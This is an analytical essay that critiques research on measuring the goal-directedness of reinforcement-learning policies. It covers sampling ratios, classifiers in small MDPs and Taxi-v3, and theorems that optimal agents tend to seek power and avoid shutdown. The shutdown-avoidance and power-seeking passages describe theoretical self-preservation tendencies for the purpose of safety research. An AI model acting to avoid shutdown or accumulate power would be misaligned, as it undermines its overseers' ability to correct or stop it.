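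Xu, Ngo and Soto suggest other intermediate methods. In uniform value sampling, one gives each state a random value, draws a reward function consistent with those values, and takes an optimal policy for it. Knowing the values removes the need to solve the Bellman equation. In uniform trajectory sampling, one starts from a random path through the environment and looks for a reward function that makes the path optimal. They do not specify how to choose among the many reward functions that fit in either method, and the resulting distribution of policies depends on that choice.

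### The ten-state experiment

To test the classifier, Xu, Ngo and Soto generated 10,000 deterministic MDPs with ten states, four actions, a self-loop at every state and γ = 0.9. For each MDP, they drew a sparse reward function as in USS. They solved half of the MDPs for optimal policies and picked actions at random for the other half. The classifier had to distinguish the optimal policies from the random ones without access to the rewards, which would have let it simply check whether a policy was optimal. Xu and Rivera report the same experiment with URS policies as well as USS ones.

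They compared logistic regression with a small neural network, which had three layers of 64 units, and gave them several sets of features:

- The policy itself, with the table of transitions and the discount rate.
- For each starting state, the number of steps before the agent enters a loop, and the length of that loop.
- For the states that the policy reaches, the number of states directly reachable from them (their "out-arrows"), and whether the policy takes a self-loop in each state.

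The first set fully describes the policy and the environment, but in a form that is hard to use. The second action may lead to state 7 in one MDP and to state 3 in the next, so the classifier has to look up where each action leads in the transition table, which logistic regression cannot do. Xu and Rivera found that adding the transition table and the discount rate made no difference in practice. They think a graph neural network, which processes states along with their connections, would be a more principled choice.

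The other sets are summaries that mean the same thing in every MDP. The loop features come from the idea that an optimal agent explores before it exploits. A deterministic policy in a finite environment always ends up in a loop. An agent that takes longer to enter its loop can reach better parts of the environment, and a longer loop can include more good transitions. The last set comes from work by Alexander Turner and colleagues on when optimal policies seek power, meaning that they keep many options open.

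Self-loops were the most predictive feature, followed by out-arrows and then the distance to a loop. Combining the features raised accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network did not do significantly better than logistic regression. Policies with more self-loops were more likely to be random, and policies that reached states with more out-arrows were more likely to be optimal. Xu, Ngo and Soto say this matches, "with weak confidence", the idea that policies optimal for some reward tend to keep more options available.

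The small gain from combining features isn't surprising, because they partly measure the same thing. In a state where the policy takes a self-loop, for example, the distance to a loop is zero, the loop has a length of one and the agent never visits any other state. Xu and Rivera conclude from the neural network's results that a better classifier would need a different architecture. The summaries may also contain little more useful information, or the two kinds of policy may overlap so much that no classifier could do much better. In environments with three or four states, one can calculate G exactly, as in the corridor. Comparing the classifier's estimates with those values would help show which explanation is right.

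### What the classifier picked up

Self-loops were so informative because an optimal policy rarely has reason to choose them, whereas a random policy often does so by chance. Every state has at least one action that keeps the agent in place, so a policy that picks among four actions at random stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average. If the agent is patient and can get from any state to any other, staying in one for ever makes sense only in the state with the best self-loop, and perhaps not even there. At γ = 0.9, an agent may also stay in a second-best state if the best one is far away, as in the corridor, but this should be uncommon.

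The experiment therefore shows that, in environments like these, policies optimal for random rewards differ statistically from random policies, and that a few hand-made features capture part of the difference. This matters because the ratio would be useless if the two distributions were the same. But the experiment is much weaker evidence that the ratio measures what people mean by goal-directedness. The labels record how the experimenters generated each policy, so a classifier that predicts them well has learned to recognise the optimal policies, which may or may not be a good model of agents with goals. Rajcic and Søgaard's general complaint that such scores indicate only how well a formal model fits also applies here.

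Xu, Ngo and Soto go somewhat further and write that coherent policies keep their options open, head for high-reward areas even when these are far away, and behave in other ways that look "agentic". They obtained these policies by maximising reward, so heading for high rewards isn't really a finding. The random policies used for comparison get stuck by accident in a quarter of the states, so almost any policy that keeps moving seems to keep its options open next to them.

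A classifier that has learned to count self-loops against a policy would wrongly rate (go, go) as the most goal-directed of the four policies, because (go, go) never takes a self-loop. With state rewards, its true ratio is 0. This mistake would be hard to notice in a larger environment, where nobody knows the true ratio.

The solver's way of breaking ties may have left a pattern in the data. When rewards are sparse, many policies can be optimal, and a solver normally returns just one. If it always breaks ties the same way, for example by taking the first of several equally good actions, a classifier that receives the policy itself may partly learn to recognise this rule.

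A commenter on the first post proposed a measure that needs no sampling or training. It uses the eigenvalues of the policy's transition probability matrix, which describe how the system settles down over repeated steps. The measure is the sum of the absolute values of their real parts, and a lower sum means a more coherent policy. In the two-state example, the sum is 1 for (stay, go) and (go, stay) and 2 for the other two policies, so the ranking agrees with G.

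For deterministic policies, this sum mainly reflects how many different loops the agent could end up in. Each self-loop adds 1, each loop of two, three or four states adds 2, and states outside a loop add nothing, however far from it they are. The sum therefore doesn't measure the distance to a loop, although one of the post's authors replied that the two roughly correspond. The commenter illustrated the difference with an agent that does nothing by default. It is in a loop wherever it starts, yet its sum equals the number of states. Giving such an agent a low coherence rating seems sensible, and the measure is easy to compute, but it suits only some goals. The commenter had in mind an agent that wants to reach a particular state and stay there. An agent that earns its reward by going round a circuit would look less coherent than one that stays still.

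### Environments in which the ratio has little to detect

The guaranteed self-loops matter a great deal. Xu, Ngo and Soto also tried MDPs in which each action leads to every state with some randomly chosen probability, and found it harder to train a classifier. They drew 10,000 reward functions in such an environment and computed an optimal policy for each. The most common policy appeared only one to three times, even with sparser rewards. They concluded that the optimal policies were spread roughly uniformly, which would put every ratio close to 1. Random deterministic MDPs gave a similar but slightly weaker result.

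This count is a fairly insensitive test. If these environments also had about a million policies, 10,000 draws spread evenly over all of them would usually produce a few dozen pairs and perhaps a triple. Draws spread evenly over only a tenth of the policies, giving each of those a ratio of 10, would also usually produce no more than triples. The results therefore rule out a strong concentration on a few policies, but not ratios of 10. Counting all the repeated policies, instead of only the most common one, would have been more informative.

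Still, there is good reason to expect ratios near 1 here. If every action scatters the agent over the whole environment, its future is much the same whatever it does, so the best action is usually the one with the highest immediate reward. When each transition has its own independent reward, every action is equally likely to have the highest. The optimal policy is then close to a random choice of action in each state, much like a policy from UPS.

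The same reasoning bears on an objection that Xu and Rivera consider, which is that a policy might maximise some reward and still be harmless, for instance because it is myopic and considers only the next step. They reply that myopic policies will tend to have low scores. They argue that if an action is best because of a very high immediate reward, many other policies that take the same action in that state will also be optimal there, so each gets only a small share of the probability. This isn't convincing as it stands, because a policy must be optimal in every state to count, and with independent continuous rewards on the transitions, almost always only one policy is.

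Their conclusion still holds for transition rewards. At γ = 0, the agent takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward in each state, so URS is identical to UPS and every policy has a ratio of exactly 1. The ratio therefore can't distinguish the policy of a myopic agent with random transition rewards from a random policy. This is not true for rewards on states. In the two-state example, an agent that looks only one step ahead still always chooses the better state, and its policy has a ratio of 2, the same as for an agent that plans forever.

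## How the verdict depends on the reward distribution

The ratios of 2 and 0 in the two-state example came from random rewards on states. Xu and Rivera also allow random rewards on transitions, and the example has four transitions: staying in A, leaving A, staying in B and leaving B. With a separate reward on each, the same four policies get different scores, which depend on how much the agent discounts future rewards and how many of the transitions have a reward.

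### Dense rewards on transitions

Suppose all four rewards are independent draws from a uniform distribution. Its range doesn't affect which policy is optimal, so we can use 0 to 1. Let a and b be the rewards for staying in A and B, and c and d the rewards for leaving them.

At γ = 0, all four ratios are 1 because the agent compares only immediate rewards and each policy is equally likely to be optimal.

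As γ approaches 1, only the long-run average reward matters. The agent can earn a reward of a per step by staying in A, b per step by staying in B, or an average of m = (c + d)/2 per step by alternating. The optimal policy is (stay, go) if a is the highest of the three, (go, stay) if b is, and (go, go) if m is. The policy (stay, stay) would be optimal only if a and b were equal, which has probability 0.

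For a given m, the probability that a and b are both below m is m². The average of m² is its variance plus its squared mean, or 1/24 + 1/4 = 7/24. UPS gives every policy a probability of 1/4, so the ratio for (go, go) is 4 × 7/24 = 7/6. By symmetry, (stay, go) and (go, stay) share the remaining 17/24 equally, and each has a ratio of 17/12.

For discount rates in between, one can check when no single change of action improves a policy. For example, (go, go) is optimal if (c + γd)/(1 + γ) is at least a and (d + γc)/(1 + γ) is at least b. Averaging over the random rewards gives

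G(go, go) = (3 + 8γ + 3γ²) / [3(1 + γ)²]

G(stay, stay) = (1 − γ)(3 + 4γ) / [3(1 + γ)]

The four ratios add up to 4, and the other two policies share what is left.

| γ | (stay, go) and (go, stay), each | (go, go) | (stay, stay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 1.36 | 1.17 | 0.12 |
| approaching 1 | 1.42 | 1.17 | 0 |

The order of the policies depends on the discount rate. Below γ = 0.5, (go, go) has the highest ratio, and above 0.5, (stay, go) and (go, stay) do. Alternating between states, as (go, go) does, suits a patient agent less often because the average of two rewards is very high less often than the single reward of a self-loop. The ratio of (go, go) never falls below 1 here, although it was 0 when the rewards were on states.

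### Sparse rewards on transitions

Now suppose that one transition has a positive reward, the others have none, and γ is above 0. If the reward is for staying in A, the only optimal policy is (stay, go), and if it is for staying in B, the only optimal policy is (go, stay). If it is for leaving either state, the agent has to return to that state to collect it again, so the only optimal policy is (go, go). If each transition is equally likely to have the reward, (go, go) is optimal half the time and has a ratio of 2. The ratio is 1 for (stay, go) and (go, stay), and 0 for (stay, stay).

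If the reward is equally likely to be positive or negative, then in half of the draws the agent only has one transition to avoid. If we split ties evenly, these draws produce each policy with probability 1/4. The ratios are therefore halfway between 1 and their values for a positive reward: 3/2 for (go, go), 1/2 for (stay, stay) and 1 for the other two policies.

The same two policies in the same environment can rank differently under different reward distributions. With dense rewards and a patient agent, (stay, go) scores higher than (go, go), 17/12 to 7/6. With one rewarded transition, it scores lower, 1 to 3/2.

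The same method gives the ratios for two or three rewarded transitions. The table below shows the values as γ approaches 1. The last row is for the recipe Xu and Rivera used in small MDPs, which draws the number of rewarded transitions at random.

| Transitions with a reward | (stay, go) and (go, stay), each | (go, go) | (stay, stay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, always positive | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, either sign | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
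| 2, either sign | 1.25 | 1.33 | 0.17 |
| 3, either sign | 1.40 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 4, either sign | 1.42 | 1.17 | 0 |
| 1 to 4 at random, either sign | 1.27 | 1.30 | 0.17 |

So even the standard versions of USS and URS rank the policies differently, though only narrowly. The most goal-directed policy is (go, go) under USS and (stay, go) or (go, stay) under URS. Under URS with state rewards, (go, go) has a ratio of 0.

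An agent with sparse rewards need not be patient, although Xu and Rivera expect its policy to be far-sighted because sparse rewards require planning ahead. With a single positive reward in a deterministic environment, the best plan is to take the shortest route to the reward and then the shortest route back to it. This plan is optimal at both γ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, so the policy contains no information about how much the agent values the distant future.

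### What changing the sparsity did in experiments

Xu and Rivera also trained a classifier to tell USS policies from URS policies in their ten-state MDPs, but it failed. They concluded that their features and classifier architectures were insufficient. The two-state example suggests that the two kinds of policy may also have differed very little. In that example, as γ approaches 1, the best possible classifier using the exact probabilities would be right only 54% of the time when telling USS from URS policies, against 62.5% when telling URS from random policies. The numbers will differ with ten states, but the recipe still gives a reward to about half of the transitions on average, so USS and URS policies probably overlap heavily there too.

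Sparser rewards also made no visible difference in the environments with random transitions. The same is true in an extreme version of the two-state example, where every action leads to A or B with probability 1/2 each. Only the immediate reward matters there, so all four ratios are 1 at any discount rate, whether the transition rewards are dense or sparse.

Xu and Rivera tested the effect of sparsity in a simulated taxi environment with 500 states, where they put rewards on states. They compared classifiers that distinguish USS from URS, varying the share of states rewarded under USS. When they raised the share from 1% to 10%, the classifiers rated all the test policies as significantly closer to USS. (Xu and Rivera use the same symbol for the rewarded share in one place and the unrewarded share in another, but 10% rewarded is the natural reading.) This is probably because USS with 50 rewarded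 states is more similar to URS than USS with five is, so a policy that clearly didn't fit USS at 1% could plausibly fit either distribution at 10%. A rating from such a classifier therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the sparsity used.

### Do short-sighted policies score low?

The calculations also allow a better test of Xu and Rivera's claim that myopic policies tend to have low scores. Someone looking for dangerous long-term planners would naturally calculate the ratio assuming patient agents, not γ = 0, and then apply it to policies that may come from myopic agents.

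With independent transition rewards, a myopic agent is equally likely to have each of the four policies. Its average score is therefore the plain average of the ratios, which is 1. An agent whose γ is close to 1 more often has one of the high-scoring policies, and its average score is

2 × (17/48 × 17/12) + 7/24 × 7/6 ≈ 1.34

Myopic agents have a lower average ratio than patient ones, as Xu and Rivera predicted. However, their average is 1, the same as for random policies, and half of them have one of the two policies with the highest ratio, 17/12. A high ratio is therefore weak evidence of patience in this environment. The average for myopic agents is also 1 in larger environments, as long as the rewards for different actions are independent and identically distributed.

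### Behaviour that no reward function singles out

Changing the reward distribution cannot help if the new distribution contains no reward function that represents the goal. In the two-state example, state rewards can make only (stay, go) or (go, stay) uniquely optimal, while transition rewards can make any of the four policies uniquely optimal. But even transition rewards can't represent every goal if a goal is a set of acceptable policies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) showed that for some sets, no such reward function makes every policy in the set optimal and every other policy worse.

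Abel and colleagues' main counterexample has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and go. The task is to take each action in exactly one state, so the acceptable policies are (stay, go) and (go, stay). If both are optimal, then staying and going are both optimal in each state, which makes (stay, stay) and (go, go) optimal too. The argument covers every Markov reward, meaning any reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They note that changing the discount rate or the transition probabilities doesn't avoid the problem either.

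*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies can be the full set of optimal policies if and only if it contains every policy that chooses from a fixed, non-empty list of acceptable actions in each state, and no others. In the two-state example, each state has three possible lists (stay, go or both), so with transition rewards, nine of the fifteen non-empty sets of deterministic policies can be the optimal set. With state rewards, only three can: (stay, go) alone, (go, stay) alone and all four policies together.

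Some of the excluded tasks are ordinary. In a grid, "always go in the same direction" allows four policies, one for each direction, but any reward that makes all four optimal also makes it optimal to change direction. Similarly, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. An agent could have either goal, but a ratio based on random Markov rewards would count only the rewards that fit the policy it chose.

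To find out how common such cases are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. They solved a linear program for each set to find a suitable reward or establish that none existed. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. More sets had a suitable reward when the acceptable policies only had to be better than the rest and didn't also have to be equally good. This is one reason to include nearly optimal policies in the sampling ratio.

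*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that later work resolves the counterexample by constructing a different set of states. For example, if the state recorded the agent's earlier action, a reward could depend on whether the agent's choices matched. But this has the same drawback as in Wentworth's test, since recording enough history makes the tailor-made reward possible again.

### Power and open options

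Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed the theory behind some of the features in Xu and Rivera's classifier. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] E_R[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Here V*_R(s) is the value of state s under an optimal policy for a state-based reward function R, and the average is over a distribution of such functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

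If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can either stay where it starts or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, the POWER of the starting state is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. If the neighbouring state has no self-loop, the agent can visit it only every other step, and the POWER of the starting state falls to about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

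In the two-state example, both A and B have a POWER of 2/3, so neither staying nor going seeks more power than the other. The ratios under state rewards still range from 0 to 2. POWER compares the states an agent could be in, while G compares complete policies. A policy can therefore have a high ratio in an environment with no power to gain.

POWER also depends on the reward distribution. If only the inescapable state can be rewarded, that state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore start with a reward function, or a distribution of them, and consider the different ways to rearrange which states get which rewards. They say that a result holds for "most" rewards if, for every starting function or distribution, it holds under at least as many rearrangements as the opposite result does.

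The main condition for their theorems is a symmetry in the environment. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and swapping states can turn everything it could do on the left into something it could do on the right. Then any reward that makes going left strictly better can be rearranged to make going right strictly better. So going right is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of a reward as going left, provided the agent can reach the states on each side only by choosing that side. The result for POWER instead requires that the agent can't return to the fork after going left.

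For agents that maximise average reward, which corresponds to γ approaching 1, a weaker symmetry is enough, involving only the loops the agent can end up in. A shutdown state is a single inescapable loop. If the agent can reach several other self-loops by staying active, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most rewards in this sense. With three self-loops including shutdown, each with a different reward, shutdown is best in a third of the rearrangements.

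If the rewards are independent and identically distributed, rearranging them leaves the distribution unchanged. The theorem then implies that, under URS with state rewards, the action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal. This gives a theoretical reason to expect the patterns that Xu and Rivera found with their classifier, although their ten-state experiments used transition rewards, to which the theorem doesn't directly apply. Turner and colleagues warn that irregular randomness in an environment can break the required symmetry.

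Keeping options open isn't always optimal, even when the symmetry between loops is present. In one example, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. The extra option requires a detour that is usually not worth taking. A classifier that scores policies by how many options they keep open would therefore make mistakes in such an environment.

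### Tendencies that do not require optimality

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the theory to agents that don't maximise anything. It covers any procedure that takes parameters, such as a reward function, and chooses an outcome. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the parameters can switch its choice from the first set to the second.

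They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. An agent can assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in six ways. Death has the highest utility in two of them, so an agent that maximises utility survives in the other four. An agent that always chose the outcome with the lowest utility would also survive in four of the six. In general, if every setting that leads to death has n distinct rearrangements that lead to survival, and no two of those settings share a rearrangement, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

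An agent that picks an outcome at random also counts as retargetable, since it is more likely to choose one of the two fruits than death, though an agent that always chooses death does not. This makes it harder to treat keeping options open as a sign of goals. Turner and Tadepalli consider five possible opening moves in Montezuma's Revenge. If five different rewards are assigned to these moves, an agent that maximises immediate reward chooses something other than "down" in four fifths of the possible assignments, but an agent that moves at random also avoids "down" four fifths of the time. An observer can infer a goal only from a tendency stronger than chance would produce, and the comparison with UPS is meant to test for this.

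Xu and Rivera suggest that a policy optimal for many rewards tends to be retargetable, and that URS therefore measures something like retargetability. But Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process, and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. A fixed policy has no reward input to rearrange, so measuring retargetability would require retraining the agent with different rewards and seeing whether its behaviour changed.

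### Is a uniform prior neutral?

The usual argument for drawing rewards from a uniform distribution is that it doesn't favour any particular goal. Scaling all the rewards doesn't change the optimal policy, the same distribution applies to every state or transition, and the uniform distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution on a given interval. Turner and colleagues argue that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking when their conditions hold. A uniform prior also serves as a reference point that lets different researchers calculate the same number.

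However, a reward distribution that treats all states alike may favor some policies over others. In the tables, (go, go) has a ratio of 0 under a distribution that treats states alike, but a ratio above 1 under one that treats transitions alike. Neither distribution is obviously more neutral.

The more serious objection is that training doesn't draw goals uniformly. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that some rearrangements of a reward may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Xu and Rivera cite Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope among the researchers who strongly disagree that capable AI will behave as a coherent maximiser. In their 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reject inferences from the number of possible goals to what training will produce. Such inferences can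 fail because the number of possibilities is informative only if training is about equally likely to arrive at each of them. In a standard example, far more functions fit a set of training data and fail on new data than fit both, yet neural networks often do well on new data.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, respond to this difficulty by restricting the set of goals. They assume that an agent learns a goal from the "training-compatible goal set", the goals that agree with the rewards it received in training. They prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it has the choice.

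The two-state example shows how conditioning on training can change the ratios. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1 and the agent spent all of its training in A with no way to leave. Training then determines only the reward for staying in A, and the other three rewards remain random. If the reward for staying in A is 0.5 and the agent is patient, the ratios are 2.63 for (stay, go), 0.96 for (go, stay), 0.42 for (go, go) and 0 for (stay, stay). When the exit opens, the agent will remain in A about two thirds of the time. If the reward for staying in A is 0 instead, the agent will leave three quarters of the time, because at least one of the untried alternatives is probably better.

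This supports Krakovna and Kramar's general idea that a goal can fit the training rewards and still lead to unwanted behaviour in a new situation. But the conclusion now depends on how good the training reward is compared with the rewards the agent imagines elsewhere, which still come from the uniform prior. In a related criticism, *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the proof assumes the agent acquires some goal consistent with training, and so replaces the assumption of optimality with another idealisation. It also cites Turner's own argument that trained policies don't necessarily optimise reward. Turner and Tadepalli had already cautioned in a footnote that although reward changes a network during training, this doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in unfamiliar situations.

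A separate criticism applies even if the prior is right. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that they offer no extended argument for the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources. Their theorems concern which options an agent keeps, and an agent can keep an option open without taking anything from anyone else.

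Another alternative to a uniform prior is to give simpler goals more weight. Xu and Rivera suggest replacing sparsity with a measure of how compressible the reward is, perhaps based on what the network under study learns most easily. This seems closer to how training works, but the result depends on the language used to describe goals. In the two-state example, four short rules reward being in A, being in B, moving and staying put, respectively. Each makes a different policy uniquely optimal, so weighting them equally makes every ratio 1. If the language has words for places but not for movement, only the rules about A and B are short. Giving all the weight to those two brings back the ratios of 2, 2, 0 and 0.

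## Classifiers tried on trained taxi policies

In the ten-state experiments, a solver produced exactly optimal policies. Real agents get their policies from training, so a useful test has to work on trained policies. Xu tried this twice in 2024, first in the follow-up post and then in the paper with Rivera. Both studies trained classifiers on simulated taxi drivers, but their results differ on how to rate an ordinary driver.

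### The taxi environment

Taxi-v3 is a standard practice problem for reinforcement learning. Its documentation, Farama Foundation's *Taxi*, describes a five-by-five grid with some internal walls and four marked squares. A passenger waits at one marked square and wants to go to another. The taxi has 25 possible positions, the passenger has five (the marked squares or inside the taxi), and there are four destinations, so there are 500 states. The agent can drive in four directions, pick up the passenger or drop the passenger off. It gets 20 for delivering the passenger, −10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or drop off, and −1 for any other step. An episode ends with the delivery or after 200 steps. Nothing is random after the episode starts, and an action that can't work, such as driving into a wall, leaves the state unchanged.

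No action changes the destination, so the environment consists of four separate problems, one for each destination. The agent acts in only 400 of the 500 states, because in the other 100 the passenger is already at the destination.

The sampling ratio is defined using optimal policies. Xu and Rivera describe solving for these as intractable here and use Q-learning instead, but that is too pessimistic. In *Value Iteration with Options and State Aggregation*, Ciosek and Silver (2015) solved a larger taxi problem, with a fuel gauge and 7,001 states, exactly in 6.43 seconds. They used value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. Value iteration requires knowing the transitions, while Q-learning doesn't, so the taxi is still a reasonable test case for methods meant for environments that can't be solved exactly.

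The policies trained with Q-learning may be far from optimal. Xu and Rivera set the discount rate to 0.99 and moved each entry of the Q-table 1% of the way to its target at each update. If staying in some state earns 1 per step, the entry for staying there should reach 100, but each visit closes only a ten-thousandth of the remaining gap. Neither study reports how well the trained agents did on their own rewards. The post concedes in a footnote that controlling for the agents' performance might have been better than controlling for the number of episodes.

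### Two studies with opposite ratings

For the post, Xu trained 50 Q-tables with random rewards on terminal states only and 50 with dense random rewards, for 1,000 episodes each. The classifiers received only the resulting policies, not the Q-values, which were much smaller in the terminal-only group. A classifier could have used that difference to tell the groups apart.

A classifier's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. Always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.69. The best classifiers in the post had losses below 0.2 on policies held out for testing. Some were graph neural networks, but only about one in eight training runs of these networks succeeded.

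Xu then applied the classifiers to three new groups of policies. The first came from agents trained on the normal taxi rewards for 20,000 episodes. The second came from Monte Carlo tree search guided by those agents' Q-tables, a method that simulates possible futures before choosing a move. For the third, Xu damaged the ordinary policies by changing 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. As intuition would suggest, the classifiers rated the damaged policies less coherent than the others.

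Xu and Rivera instead put the sparse rewards on a random 1% of states, trained for 10,000 episodes, and used an ensemble of about 40 graph networks, each with two layers of 16 units.

| | Follow-up post | Xu and Rivera |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the sparse group | Terminal states only | 1% of all states |
| Training of each policy | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
| Ordinary taxi policies look | Sparse | Dense |
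| Effect of training taxi agents longer | Rating falls after about 10,000 episodes | None |
| Effect of changing 70 to 80 actions | Rating falls | None |

The post treats the decline after 10,000 episodes as a warning that classifying an agent may require about as much computation as training it. In the paper, the probability of "sparse" stayed near zero for taxi agents trained for anywhere from a few dozen to tens of thousands of episodes. Xu and Rivera welcome this because it suggests that briefly trained policies are good enough for training a classifier. But an agent trained for 200 episodes drives much worse than one trained for 20,000, so the similar ratings may simply mean that the classifier is insensitive to this difference in skill.

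### What an ordinary taxi policy should score

We can work out whether the sampling ratio should be high or low for a fully trained taxi agent by considering policies that always deliver the passenger by a shortest route.

Under dense state rewards, such a policy is almost never optimal. In every state where the agent acts, either picking up or dropping off is impossible, and trying it leaves the taxi where it is. The agent can therefore stay in any state and collect its reward r at every step, which is worth 100r at γ = 0.99. Delivering the passenger ends the episode and gives a reward of at most 1. For a given destination, heading straight for delivery is optimal everywhere only if none of the 100 states has a reward above 0.01. A reward drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 meets this condition with probability 0.505, so the probability that all 400 states across the destinations meet it is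 about 10⁻¹¹⁹.

Under the paper's sparse rewards, five states have a sizeable reward. Shortest-route delivery is optimal if four of them are the four delivery states, all with positive rewards, and the fifth is a state the agent can't reach. The chance of this is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, ignoring the rare case where a delivery reward is itself close to zero. Both chances are tiny, but the sparse one is more than 10¹⁰⁰ times larger. By the paper's definition, an ordinary taxi policy should therefore look overwhelmingly sparse, but the classifiers gave the opposite result.

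Xu and Rivera suggest that taxi policies resemble dense ones because the taxi's big reward is available only once, while an agent with random sparse rewards can loop and collect them repeatedly. This explains why taxi policies look different from the sparse examples, but not why they resemble the dense ones, since an agent with dense rewards would normally loop too. Like the Bayesian test, the classifier has to choose between two explanations even when both fit badly.

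The post probably got the expected answer because of how it defined sparse rewards. A taxi episode can reach its goal in only four states, one for each destination. If these were the terminal states that Xu rewarded, each had a positive reward half the time, and when it did, the best policy for that destination was to deliver the passenger as fast as possible. About half of the sparse group's behaviour would therefore have been ordinary taxi driving, and about three of its 50 policies would have aimed to deliver to all four destinations, so the classifier would have been trained on examples of the behaviour it later had to rate.

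The paper's sparse group contains much less sparse behaviour than its name suggests. With five rewarded states spread over four separate problems, about 59% of the problems have no positive reward within reach. (With 10% of states rewarded, fewer than 1% of problems lack one.) When no positive reward is within reach, the agent's behaviour depends on the other states, to which Xu and Rivera gave tiny random rewards to avoid ties. Tiny dense rewards produce the same policies as large ones, so in more than half of a typical sparse policy, the agent was pursuing dense rewards, apart from avoiding an occasional bad state.

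### Tree search and staying put

The post includes tree search because researchers often cite it as a program that really looks for ways to reach a goal. In the paper, the classifiers rated the tree-search policies roughly the same as the ordinary taxi policies, but with less confidence. Xu and Rivera suspect that the classifiers generalised badly to policies made this way. The comparison also depended on the choice of classifiers, since those with a higher test loss tended to rate the tree-search policies lower.

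It isn't clear what result would have counted as success. The classifier receives a list of actions, and a search guided by a good Q-table will mostly choose the actions that the table recommends. If the search and the table produce nearly the same list, their ratings should also be nearly the same.

The paper also compares URS with random policies (UPS). For this comparison, Xu and Rivera trained the taxi agents for only ten episodes to avoid numerical problems. Ten episodes is at most 2,000 steps, fewer than the Q-table's 2,400 entries, so the agents had barely begun to learn. The classifiers still strongly rated their policies as optimal for some dense reward.

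One possible reason is how the code breaks ties. The Q-learning code for Taxi in the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) is typical. It starts with a table of zeros and picks the first of several equal entries. In the 100 states where the agent never acts, all six entries stay at zero, so every trained policy picks south, the first action. A random policy would do this in all 100 states with probability 6⁻¹⁰⁰. If Xu and Rivera's code worked the same way, a classifier could separate trained from random policies perfectly without learning anything about goals. The post mentions that telling URS from UPS policies was very easy in practice.

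How often the taxi stays put also helps distinguish trained policies from random ones. Picking up and dropping off are nearly always impossible, and about a third of all driving moves hit a wall, so a random policy leaves the taxi where it is in about 54% of states. A good policy wastes no moves. Xu and Rivera also altered the taxi policies. In each state where the taxi stayed put, they replaced the action, with probability one half, with one that moved it. They were surprised that the classifiers rated the altered policies even more strongly as URS, since an agent with dense rewards should tend to stay in good states. The result is less surprising given that the alternative to URS was a policy that leaves the taxi in place in more than half of states.

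### Damaged policies and swapped actions

The damage test from the post failed in the paper. Xu and Rivera again changed 70 to 80 of the 500 actions, about 15%, but the ratings stayed roughly the same. If the changes are spread evenly, a ten-step route avoids all of them only about 20% of the time, so most trips should go wrong.

They then swapped actions in pairs in the damaged policies: south with north, east with west, and picking up with dropping off. A taxi that had been driving towards its passenger now drove away. The ratings still didn't change. Xu and Rivera call this strong evidence that the classifiers were not measuring coherence in Wentworth's sense, and think the classifiers were tracking how often a policy stays put. This fits the finding in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* that self-loops predict the ratings in small MDPs.

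We think this explanation is probably broadly right, though the swap sometimes changes whether the taxi stays put. For example, a taxi in the top row that should go south now drives into the wall. The classifier's design may also have contributed. A two-layer graph network normally combines information from states at most two steps apart. It can detect a taxi that stands still or shuttles between two squares, but it can't directly follow a route across the grid to determine whether the passenger arrives.

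The ratings may also have had little room to fall. If the damage test used the classifiers that compare sparse with dense rewards, the undamaged policies' probability of "sparse" was already close to zero. In the post, the ratings started high, so damage could lower them.

The damaged policies may not have been incoherent in the intended sense either. Following Wentworth, Xu and Rivera describe them as optimal for no value function. But the taxi can't change its destination, so we can give a value of 1 to every state with one particular destination and 0 to all the others. Nothing the taxi does then affects the outcome, so every policy passes the final-state test. Testing each destination separately would help only a little, because a policy still passes if there is even one state it never moves into. The unchanged ratings therefore don't contradict Wentworth's test. They still count against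 the classifiers, because a measure of goal-directedness ought to distinguish a taxi that delivers its passengers from one that gets stuck on the way.

### The Bellman-error check

Xu and Rivera considered whether Wentworth's definition was the right standard in the first place. They trained a taxi agent on the normal rewards and, every 400 episodes, calculated the average over the Q-table of

|Q(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)|

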